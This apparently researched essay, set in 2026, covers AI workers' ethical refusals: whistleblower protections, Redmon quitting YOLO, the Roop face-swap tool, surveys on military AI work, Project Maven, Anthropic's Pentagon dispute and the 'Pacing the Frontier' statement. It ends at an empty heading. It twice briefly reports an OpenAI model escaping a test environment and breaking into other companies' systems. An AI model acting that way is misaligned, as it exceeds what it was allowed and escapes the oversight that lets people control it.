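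An engineer whose objections fail inside the company can tell a regulator or the public, but contracts at frontier laboratories have made this expensive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the choice Daniel Kokotajlo faced when he left OpenAI in 2024: sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, or risk losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after the press reported on its terms. Sam Altman said he was "embarrassed" by them, according to TechRepublic.

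In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns outside the company. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks involved nothing illegal.

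The signatories wanted companies to commit to four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and no withholding of earned shares from critics
- an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body
- a culture in which staff may raise risks openly, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

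The last is the most contentious, because a company has good reasons to keep some secrets, and details of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker. The signatories partly allowed for this by accepting that employees should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists.

All but one of the seven named signatories had already left the company they were associated with or criticising; the exception was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The people who most wanted to speak were evidently very afraid of retaliation.

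Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and neither can a colleague deciding whether to speak up, who may keep quiet to be safe.

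### Whistleblower protection in late 2026

The United States has no general federal law that protects whistleblowers in private companies. Government employees are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but private-sector workers are mostly protected only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as financial fraud. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the OpenAI model that broke out of a test and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw this coming and warned the government.

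California has gone furthest on AI specifically. Its 2025 law, SB 53, forbids developers of the most capable models to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and, according to the text on FindLaw, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that developers must share the reports with directors and officers at least every quarter, except any director or officer who is accused.

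California's whistleblower protection is narrow. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) reproduces the definition of a catastrophic risk, which must threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the law protects employees who warn about such risks if their job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents, though other employees can probably still use the internal channel to report a breach of the law. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

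Suppose a safety tester at a Californian laboratory believes that a model's medical advice will seriously injure about 20 people. Her job qualifies her for protection under SB 53, but the danger is too small. A colleague who writes billing software finds evidence that the model could help someone poison thousands. That danger is large enough, but his job probably doesn't qualify. Neither can count on SB 53 unless the company has also broken a law. The narrow definition spares companies from disputes over vague or trivial warnings, but it also excludes many of the harms that engineers report.

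Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply the broader "substantial and specific danger" test to AI workers nationwide. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double the lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with bipartisan support, and it went to a committee. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the original bill in October.

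New York is an exception among the states because its law protects more than just people who report illegal acts. In September 2026, its attorney general asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The portal gives engineers a place to report, but they still need protection if their employer identifies them. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that American law also punishes people for choosing the wrong audience, and that protection should depend on the warning rather than on who hears it.

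### Joseph Redmon and YOLO

Some people stop doing the work altogether. Joseph Redmon created YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a popular free program that quickly finds and labels objects in pictures. On 20 February 2020 he wrote on Twitter that he had stopped computer vision research "because I saw the impact my work was having". He had loved the work but could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy. The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits* reproduces the tweet.

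Joseph Redmon had already expressed doubts in his paper on YOLO's third version, where he remarked sarcastically that the military, which funds much of this research, had never done anything bad. He also wrote that researchers owed it to the world to consider the harm their work might do. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) reports that his tweet came during an argument about a new NeurIPS conference rule requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their papers.

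Redmon's departure delayed the technology only briefly, if at all, because other people continued developing YOLO almost immediately. By June 2020, Alexey Bochkovskiy, Chien-Yao Wang and Hong-Yuan Mark Liao had produced a fourth version, according to El Bruno (2020), a programmer's blog. That same month, Clark (2020), in *Import AI 201*, reported another version by a different developer. Ultralytics, a company founded by Glenn Jocher, has continued to build YOLO models.

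But Redmon had promised only to stop contributing to YOLO, not to stop YOLO itself, and he later returned to AI. On his website, he describes the thinking he did after "leaving AI research" and says he now works at Ai2, a research institute, on models that analyse observations of the Earth for environmental and humanitarian groups. This work is close to his old field, but for users he approves of. In 2026 he spoke about his concerns at a workshop on AI for peace, where having created YOLO and then left it presumably helped him get a hearing.

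### An abandoned face-swapping tool

Roop was a face-swapping program that needed only one picture of a person's face and no training. It had a built-in check meant to block inappropriate material. The owner took a break in July and August 2023. In the notice at the top of the project's page, *Roop*, the owner writes that another developer with write access added a "problematic video" to the documentation during this time, and nobody raised it for two weeks. The owner called this a complete breach of trust and gave up the project, saying they had no time or interest in overseeing "a software with such ethical issues".

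This is a less clear-cut ethical refusal than Redmon's. The owner also mentions a lack of time, and another version of the notice on *Roop* gives only a lack of interest or time as the reason. The owner seems to have ended the project more because of a colleague's behaviour than because of discovering that people could misuse face-swapping. The built-in check shows the owner already knew about that risk.

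The owner did not withdraw the program either, and the notice tells visitors they can still use it. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, lists about 30,000 stars and 6,900 forks. One fork, roop-unleashed, began in June 2023, before the trouble. Its changelog, on *roop unleashed*, records new releases that August and October, and Ecosyste.ms' *roop-unleashed* shows its developer was still updating the code in December 2024. The fork had about 2,400 stars, far fewer than the original, so the shutdown may have scattered roop's users, but anyone who wanted a maintained version could find one.

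### Leaving or staying

The usual argument against leaving is that the employer will hire someone else. One of Widder and colleagues' respondents turned down a contract, saw the company give it to another developer, and wished he had taken it and done a bad job. Employees left Palantir, a data-analysis company, over its contract with the American immigration authorities. The contract continued, although Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said some of his favourite employees were among those who left.

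An engineer who stays at a company can keep arguing, and sees problems before the public does. One interviewee suggested rising into management to change things, but admitted that this would mean compromising one's ideals quite heavily on the way up. Staying also means continuing to do the work, and an engineer who wins a small privacy improvement while making a surveillance product much faster may have done more harm than good.

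Leaving works best when the engineer is hard to replace. The consultant on the debt project was the only person with serious software skills, and doubted that the others could put the model into use. The contractor who had objected to tracking workers quit, and later heard that the client had cancelled his project. He thought a resignation made the consulting firm look unable to manage the job. Redmon, by contrast, had already published his code, so competent strangers could continue his work without him.

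A rough calculation shows how close the choice between staying and leaving can be. Suppose an engineer is building a tracking tool that a company will use for 60 months. If she stays, she has a 20% chance of winning a change that removes half the harm, which reduces the expected harm by 10%. If she leaves, there is a 4% chance that the project collapses. Otherwise, her departure delays it by three months, or 5% of its life. Leaving therefore reduces the expected harm by about 9%, slightly less than staying. But if her replacement would also object, with half her chance of success, leaving reduces it by about 13% and becomes the better choice. Engineers rarely know any of these numbers, and the replacement's chance of success is probably the hardest to guess. Assuming that the replacement won't object also gives an engineer a convenient reason to stay and keep her salary.

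The calculation leaves out that former employees can warn the public more freely, as the names on the Right to Warn letter suggest, though what they know goes out of date. It also leaves out conscience, since many people don't want to build something they think is wrong even if somebody else certainly will. Redmon's explanation reads more like a matter of conscience than a forecast of what would happen to YOLO.

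An engineer's leverage also depends on whether she acts alone. A company can replace one engineer in a few months, but may have to abandon a project if ten leave together. One interviewee said that management takes an ultimatum more seriously when it might lose "a big chunk of employees". Staff at AI companies have sometimes acted together, as in the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees, the consultant from the debt project, had tried to organise a union alone.

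## Willingness to build AI for the military

Military use was the most common objection when researchers asked software engineers about their own ethical concerns. Survey questions about what AI practitioners would refuse to build have also been most precise on military work. What practitioners say can be compared with what they and their employers did in two large public disputes, one at Google in 2018, shortly before the first of these surveys, and one at several frontier laboratories in 2026.

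### What conference authors said they would refuse

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey between September and October 2019. Each person was asked whether they supported other researchers in their country working on two applications, chosen at random from lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and military logistics.

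Of the respondents, 58% strongly opposed AI for autonomous weapons, 20% for surveillance and 6% for logistics. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), the averages were −1.3 for autonomous weapons, −0.3 for surveillance and 0.5 for logistics, so respondents slightly favoured logistics on balance.

Respondents who opposed a kind of work then said what they would do if their organisation took it up. Of those who opposed autonomous weapons, 75% would avoid the project themselves, 42% would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% would do nothing. As a share of all respondents, 31% would resign or threaten to, and 25% would speak out in the media or online. Dividing 31% by 42% gives about 74%, the share of all respondents who opposed the work at least somewhat.

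Many respondents risked little by saying they would resign or threaten to resign. People who replied were more likely to work in universities than people who did not, and few university departments are likely to start building autonomous weapons soon. The question also combined resigning and threatening to resign in one answer, so a researcher who threatened to leave but stayed would still have kept to her answer.

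Some of the opposition may have come from distrust of armed forces. Respondents working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to develop AI in the public interest at 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.56 among the American public. But distrust does not explain why respondents objected much less to logistics than to weapons, since an army would use both.

### An experiment with the Pentagon as the only customer

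Engineers at American companies were less hostile when asked about doing such work themselves. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey that CSET emailed to about 4,000 people with AI skills in six metropolitan areas between March and May 2020. It received 160 responses (4%). Of the 140 people who answered the general question about working on a Pentagon-funded AI project, 38% felt positive, 39% neutral and 24% negative.

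In an experiment within the survey, each participant read about one randomly assigned, invented Pentagon contract that their employer might bid for. The project would either predict extreme weather for disaster relief, give soldiers augmented-reality headsets to make them more effective in battle, or improve the Pentagon's back-office operations. The relief and battlefield projects each had an American version and a version with allies.

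Of the 21 people offered the American disaster-relief project, 86% were willing to work on it, as were 81% of the 26 offered relief work with allies. Only 42% of the 19 people offered the American battlefield project were willing. Overall, 64% were willing, which implies about 55% for the other two groups combined, who were offered battlefield work with allies or back-office work.

These groups are very small, so the 44-point gap between American relief work and American battlefield work could be anywhere from about 17 to 70 points, though it is too large to be due to chance. The Pentagon was the customer in every version, so the gap must come from the project's purpose, not from dislike of the Pentagon.

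However, a project's "purpose" covers more than its potential for harm. Respondents were less willing to work on back-office software than on disaster relief, even though back-office software is about as far from killing as defence work gets. They chose interesting problems as a benefit of defence work more often than any other, so some may have found the back-office project dull.

The experiment never changed the customer, so it also doesn't show that purpose matters more than the customer. Testing that would require offering the same weather project to one group on behalf of the Pentagon and to another on behalf of the National Weather Service. The customer clearly matters to some people. Respondents who felt negative about Pentagon work often disagreed with the department's mission, an objection that only one positive respondent chose. Even so, 45% of the negative group said administrative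 or non-combat work would make them more willing.

Very few of Aiken and colleagues' respondents considered resigning, even over the battlefield project. This probably differs from the 31% in the earlier survey largely because a headset is much less objectionable than an autonomous weapon. Military work was also a more realistic prospect for these respondents, since 63% worked at companies that had held a Pentagon contract since 2015.

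### RAND's scenarios

Between December 2020 and April 2021, the research institute RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers about more specific military uses of AI, according to Edwards (2022), in *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley*. They worked for three large Silicon Valley companies or for defence contractors, or were graduates of top computer science departments. The scenarios varied in distance from the battlefield, destructiveness and the amount of human oversight, according to iHLS's *AI for Military Uses*.

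In a later comparison of the two surveys, CSET reports that 71% of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised. Many were also concerned about AI that recommends lethal force and leaves the decision to a person. But respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with protective and non-battlefield uses, such as auditing accounts, planning supplies and using force to intercept unmanned weapons. Their comfort with the last use is surprising, because software that shoots down a drone may have a lot in common with software that shoots at people.

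Nearly 90% of RAND's respondents thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies from foreign aggression, and over three quarters of each group saw China and Russia as serious threats. About a third of the engineers at the Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. Fewer than 2% of those engineers had served in the armed forces, compared with almost 20% of the engineers at defence contractors.

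RAND's response rate was 1.1%, which implies about 107,000 invitations. Engineers who want nothing to do with the military could easily have deleted the questionnaire, which would make comfort with military work look more common than it is. The sponsor, the Department of Defense, also had an interest in the subject. Ryseff's recruitment plan, in *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*, cites rising employee activism as a reason for the study, and the department's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies* confirms that the department paid for it.

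| Use of AI | Response | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting extreme weather for disaster relief | 81–86% willing to work on it | Aiken and colleagues |
| Military logistics | 6% strongly opposed | Zhang and colleagues |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 20% strongly opposed | Zhang and colleagues |
| Headsets for American soldiers in battle | 42% willing to work on it | Aiken and colleagues |
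| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% strongly opposed | Zhang and colleagues |
| Lethal force without supervision | 71% uncomfortable | RAND |

The figures of 42% willing and 58% opposed are not comparable because they measure different things. An engineer can be comfortable with the army using AI to plan deliveries and still prefer to work on video games. Within each survey, though, answers varied greatly depending on how the AI would be used, and respondents viewed software that kills without supervision least favorably wherever researchers asked about it.

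### The case for defence work

Aiken and colleagues asked respondents for the most convincing reason to take a Pentagon project, and about 65% wrote about doing good, most often for their country. When asked for the best reason to refuse, 59% wrote about doing harm. Many people on both sides were evidently worried about whether the work would leave people safer.

Executives who support defence work often begin by citing the needs of soldiers. Alex Karp of Palantir argued in 2020 that people who ask others to put themselves in danger have a duty to equip them. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave a similar reason for bidding on a Pentagon cloud contract, and added that taking part would give Microsoft a say in how the military uses new technology. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, warned that the United States would be "in trouble" if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon.

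An executive at Anduril, a defence technology company, complained of a belief in Silicon Valley that the military "shouldn't have these technologies", according to Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020). RAND's results suggest that few engineers believe this; most objected to particular uses.

Better technology may also save lives. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, quotes a Pentagon unit's promise that experimental drones will "put fewer people in the line of fire". But the center warns that many such claims are untested, and that AI errors can lead soldiers to mistake civilians for targets. Even a weapon that protects the soldiers who use it could increase total deaths if commanders order more strikes because each is cheaper and safer for their own side.

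The argument from foreign threats mostly persuades people who already feel positive about Pentagon work. Of these respondents, 40% said a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do it, compared with 9% of those who felt negative about it.

A majority of Aiken and colleagues' respondents said that limiting the work to basic research would make them more willing to accept Pentagon money. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, doubt that basic research is so clearly separate from warfighting. They studied the Pentagon's calls for AI research proposals from 2007 to 2023, and argue that the funding enlists academics in warfighting. If they are right, the distinction may matter much less to the Pentagon than to a researcher who accepts its grant for basic work on image recognition.

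### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon pilot to develop software that detects and classifies objects in drone footage. Google won an 18-month contract to work on it. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, which said that "Google should not be in the business of war". Some staged a walkout, and several resigned.

Google let the contract lapse and said it would not support the use of AI in weapons. Of the respondents Zhang and colleagues surveyed a year later, 59% supported this decision and 9% opposed it.

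The "several" resignations over Maven seem very few beside the 31% who told Zhang and colleagues they would resign or threaten to. The comparison is a little unfair, because Maven analysed video and did not fire at anything. Google also gave in and did not renew the contract, so nobody can know how many more employees would have left if it had. Signing a letter was easier than resigning, and it worked, so most of the signatories did not have to decide whether to leave.

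Microsoft employees protested the same year, asking the company to drop its bid for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud-computing project. Microsoft defended the bid in public and won the contract in October 2019. JEDI may have been harder to oppose because cloud storage can hold payrolls as well as targeting data, and the surveys suggest that engineers object much less to such general services than to work on weapons. Maven was also only a pilot, so Google could leave at the end of its contract without giving up a main line of business.

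The 2018 protest and Google's withdrawal changed who built Maven and may have delayed it, but the military still ended up with a far more capable version. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, with Anthropic's Claude running inside it, in a 2026 campaign called Operation Epic Fury. The system helped generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

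### Anthropic's two conditions

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). By the court's account, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic then loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". These conditions are close to what one would expect from the surveys, since they rule out the uses that worry practitioners most and allow nearly everything else.

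In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, directed it to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until the 27th to accept that language, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter in support, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their employers to refuse the same two uses. The title referred to the danger that the Pentagon would get its way by playing the labs off against one another.

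On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. CGTN (2026) reported that no American company had publicly received this label before.

By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Google also signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon. Common Dreams reported that hundreds of Google workers were demanding at the same time that Pichai keep the company's models out of covert work. In September, soon after the 180 days had run out, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was nearly complete.

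None of this proves that Google or OpenAI agreed to the two uses Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon probably asked for them, given Hegseth's instruction about "any lawful use", but outsiders rarely see what a company accepted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on records of the Pentagon's dealings with four AI companies, and The Intercept had to sue to get those records. Most employees probably know little more than outsiders, so it is hard for them to tell whether their own protest has failed.

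### Why staff won in 2018 and not in 2026

In 2018 Google's employees needed only one company to give up one contract, but keeping the Pentagon from the two disputed uses in 2026 would have required every capable supplier to refuse. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had each independently had an 80% chance of refusing after Anthropic did, the chance of all three refusing would have been 0.8³, or about 51%. In general, if each of *n* suppliers independently refuses with probability *p*, the chance that they all refuse is *pⁿ*, which falls quickly as *n* grows. The number of suppliers had grown by July 2026, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) depicted Meta, xAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI as holders of defence contracts.

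A joint letter is a sensible response to this problem, because each company can refuse more easily if it expects its rivals to do the same. If the letter had raised the chance of refusal at Google and OpenAI to 95% each, the chance that all three companies refused would have risen to about 72%. But its signatories worked at only two of the three. If xAI was certain to accept, staff at Google and OpenAI could not have kept the Pentagon from finding a supplier, although they could still have kept their own employers from becoming one.

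Refusing had also become more expensive. Google lost a small contract in 2018, and the government did not punish it. In 2026 Google's managers could see the supply-chain label that had just been imposed on Anthropic. The label restricted defence contractors as well as the Pentagon, so it also put Anthropic's business with other customers at risk.

Management's own opinion probably mattered as much as any letter. At Anthropic the chief executive refused, and the company kept its conditions even after losing the contract. Microsoft's president was committed to the JEDI bid, and employees who objected failed to stop it. Among these cases, staff seem to have changed their employer's mind only at Google in 2018, and even there the company may have had other reasons for dropping the pilot, which was attracting bad publicity.

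### Whether a supplier can set conditions

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, so the company had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation in March and ruled it unlawful in August. She found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no proper chance to respond. She did not believe that officials feared sabotage, because they had considered forcing Anthropic to supply its model on the grounds that it was essential to national security, and had kept negotiating for a contract right after labelling the company a threat. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

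The federal appeals court in Washington, however, refused in April to suspend the other designation while the case continued, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered part of the contract, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

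This fear has some basis, because a general who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work, and a company that objects to a use could train the next version to refuse it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI should not keep control over lawful military uses. In April, CGTN quoted Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", should control military operations.

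The principle is attractive because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. But it makes the law the only limit, and some uses of AI are lawful mainly because no legislature has considered them yet. The Pentagon also didn't need a label designed for security threats to address a worry about reliability. It could have ended the contract and bought from another company, as it did anyway.

Thayer's distinction between declining business and attaching conditions to it is awkward for most practitioners. Google withdrew in 2018, which Thayer thinks it had the right to do. Anthropic sold its model for most military purposes but excluded two, which is much closer to what engineers in all three surveys said they wanted. If suppliers can't attach conditions, an engineer who is happy to work on logistics but not on autonomous weapons may have to choose between helping with both and helping with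 neither.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where nothing suggests hostility or a bad motive. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

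## Laboratory employees who ask for AI development to be slowed

Many employees of frontier laboratories think the systems they build could be very dangerous, but they expect other laboratories to carry on if theirs stops. Similarly, a supplier that refuses the Pentagon may lose the work to a rival, as Anthropic did in 2026. In July 2026 more than a thousand of these employees asked the US government to help make it possible for everyone to slow down together.

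### The race argument

Suppose only two laboratories can build the most advanced AI, and each must choose between slowing down and continuing at full speed. The numbers below are invented ratings of how good each outcome looks to each laboratory's staff, counting both safety and commercial position.

| | B slows | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A continues** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

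If lab B slows, lab A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by slowing, because slowing alone loses it customers and influence while the danger remains. Each lab does better by continuing whatever the other does, so both continue and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by slowing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to the AI companies.

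With these numbers, stopping alone makes A worse off and gives B its best outcome. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes Anthropic's similar view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else.

An agreement with a penalty of more than 1 point for breaking it makes slowing the better choice for a laboratory, whatever the other one does. But the penalty only applies if somebody notices the breach, so if inspectors catch only half of all breaches, it must be more than 2 points to have the same effect. This is why people who accept the race argument tend to ask for ways to check what laboratories are doing, and for a government to enforce the rules. Competitors may also break antitrust law if they agree among themselves to slow down.

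The problem is easier to solve if the laboratories are frightened enough. Suppose A and B both think that racing ahead of a cautious rival is itself dangerous, and value that outcome at 2 instead of 4. Each now prefers to slow down if the other does, so they mainly need to trust each other. Some of the July signatories seem to have had this version in mind. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in all the laboratories, and in both China and the United States, see that the others want to slow down too.

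The table also assumes that B's speed does not depend on A's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If each new model from A makes B hurry, A would slow B down a little by slowing itself, and stopping alone would achieve more than it does in the table.

### Other reasons for staying, and whether they are excuses

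Staff also build AI because they expect it to do a lot of good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He also fears that authoritarian governments will take the lead if careful companies hold back.

Another reason is influence over the rest of the industry. Amodei calls his version of this a "Race to the Top". For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He believes AI is safer overall than it would have been without Anthropic. That is hard to check, since nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, and Amodei has an obvious interest in the answer.

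Another reason for safety researchers to work at a frontier laboratory is that they need advanced models to study. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He compares studying these risks in such weak models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Critics can reply that "someone else will do it" is an excuse. Every laboratory can truthfully say it about the others, as the maintainers of rival face-swapping programs could, and the result is a race that none of them admits to being in. The same reasoning would excuse almost any profitable harm that more than one party is willing to cause. It is also a weak defense for the founders of a new laboratory, because they added a competitor to the race they were worried about.

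The race argument shows that a laboratory may achieve little by stopping alone, but people sometimes refuse to take part in things they can't prevent. Amodei himself writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. By the race argument, that would only help its rivals, so even he seems to accept that there is a point at which "someone else will do it" is not a good enough reason to continue. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, who manages operations staff at Anthropic, apparently thinks the industry has passed that point. While working there, she called building things smarter than humans, without knowing how to control them, "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

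One would expect people who sincerely believe the race argument to ask for binding rules, because rules would remove the reason for racing. But asking requires very little sacrifice from them, since they can keep working at full speed until the rules take effect.

### The 2023 pause letter

An earlier open letter asked for much more, calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published it on 22 March 2023. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the letter gained over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. The institute had personally approached hundreds of prominent researchers and industry figures before publication.

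Struckman and Kupiec, who were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to know why these early signatories had signed. They emailed the first hundred with public addresses, along with nearly all the early signatories connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Most of those they describe were academics, but they also heard from company executives and software developers.

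Almost none of these signatories expected the letter to lead to a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that anyone who signed did. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter although he "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory had not read all of it.

The signatories mainly wanted the letter to attract attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act, and thought a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Others wanted to reach the public. Some sympathised with the developers, whom they saw as trapped by competition, and hoped to make it easier for developers to be careful. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Perilli doubted that this would work on people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver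 AGI.

The institute had written about losing control of AI, but only a few signatories shared that focus. Many were more worried about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs or the concentration of power. One exception was James Koppel, a programming-languages researcher, who argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. The median respondent to AI Impacts' survey gave a 5% chance of an outcome about that bad, so by Koppel's standard that respondent should also have wanted to stop.

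Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a course, and they let the interviewees approve how it represented them. People who were embarrassed to have signed may also have ignored the email. Even so, the paper is good evidence that the number of signatures on a letter is a poor measure of how many people believe in its demand.

### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (28 July 2026) is a short statement by employees of frontier AI companies. They write that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They add that society may need the option to "buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

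The signatories want the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory tools that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They do not ask anyone to slow down now, and they do not specify what the tools would be, who would control them or what should trigger their use. However, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a wire story carried by ABC11, presented the statement as a call to slow development.

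A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. The disclosure alarmed people throughout the industry, and at least one signatory, a data engineer at Meta, gave it as a reason for signing.

On the day the list of signatories appeared, a GitHub user saved a copy in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). The copy has 1,134 names, including 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The total passed 1,200 the next day.

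*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said AI might at some point advance so fast that the world would need to pace it, and Sam Altman told reporters the company had helped shape the wording. The companies' support makes the statement very different from a protest. An employee who signs something her chief executive has also signed takes much less risk than the former OpenAI staff behind the Right to Warn letter did. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 (24%) signed anonymously.

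Seventy people also left comments, which show how much they disagreed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" in order to survive. His colleague David Clyde feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google worried that a badly designed attempt at pacing could do more harm than good. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, another AI company, warned that many proposals for a pause would leave control of AI in a few hands.

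Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). That is probably true of many, but the comments by Gao and Clyde suggest that others want something close to a pause.

### What share of staff signed

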